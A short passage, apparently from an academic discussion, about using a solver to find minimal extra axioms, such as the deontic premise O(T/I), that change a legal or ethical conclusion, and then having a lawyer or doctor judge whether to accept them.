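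Wang and colleagues suggest using a solver to find the smallest set of extra axioms that would change a label from "neutral", then asking a lawyer whether to accept them. One could do the same with proofs in ethics. O(T/I) is a very small addition, so the solver might well return it. But a doctor asked to approve the premise "if the patient is incompetent, they ought to get this treatment" would probably ask whether the treatment works.
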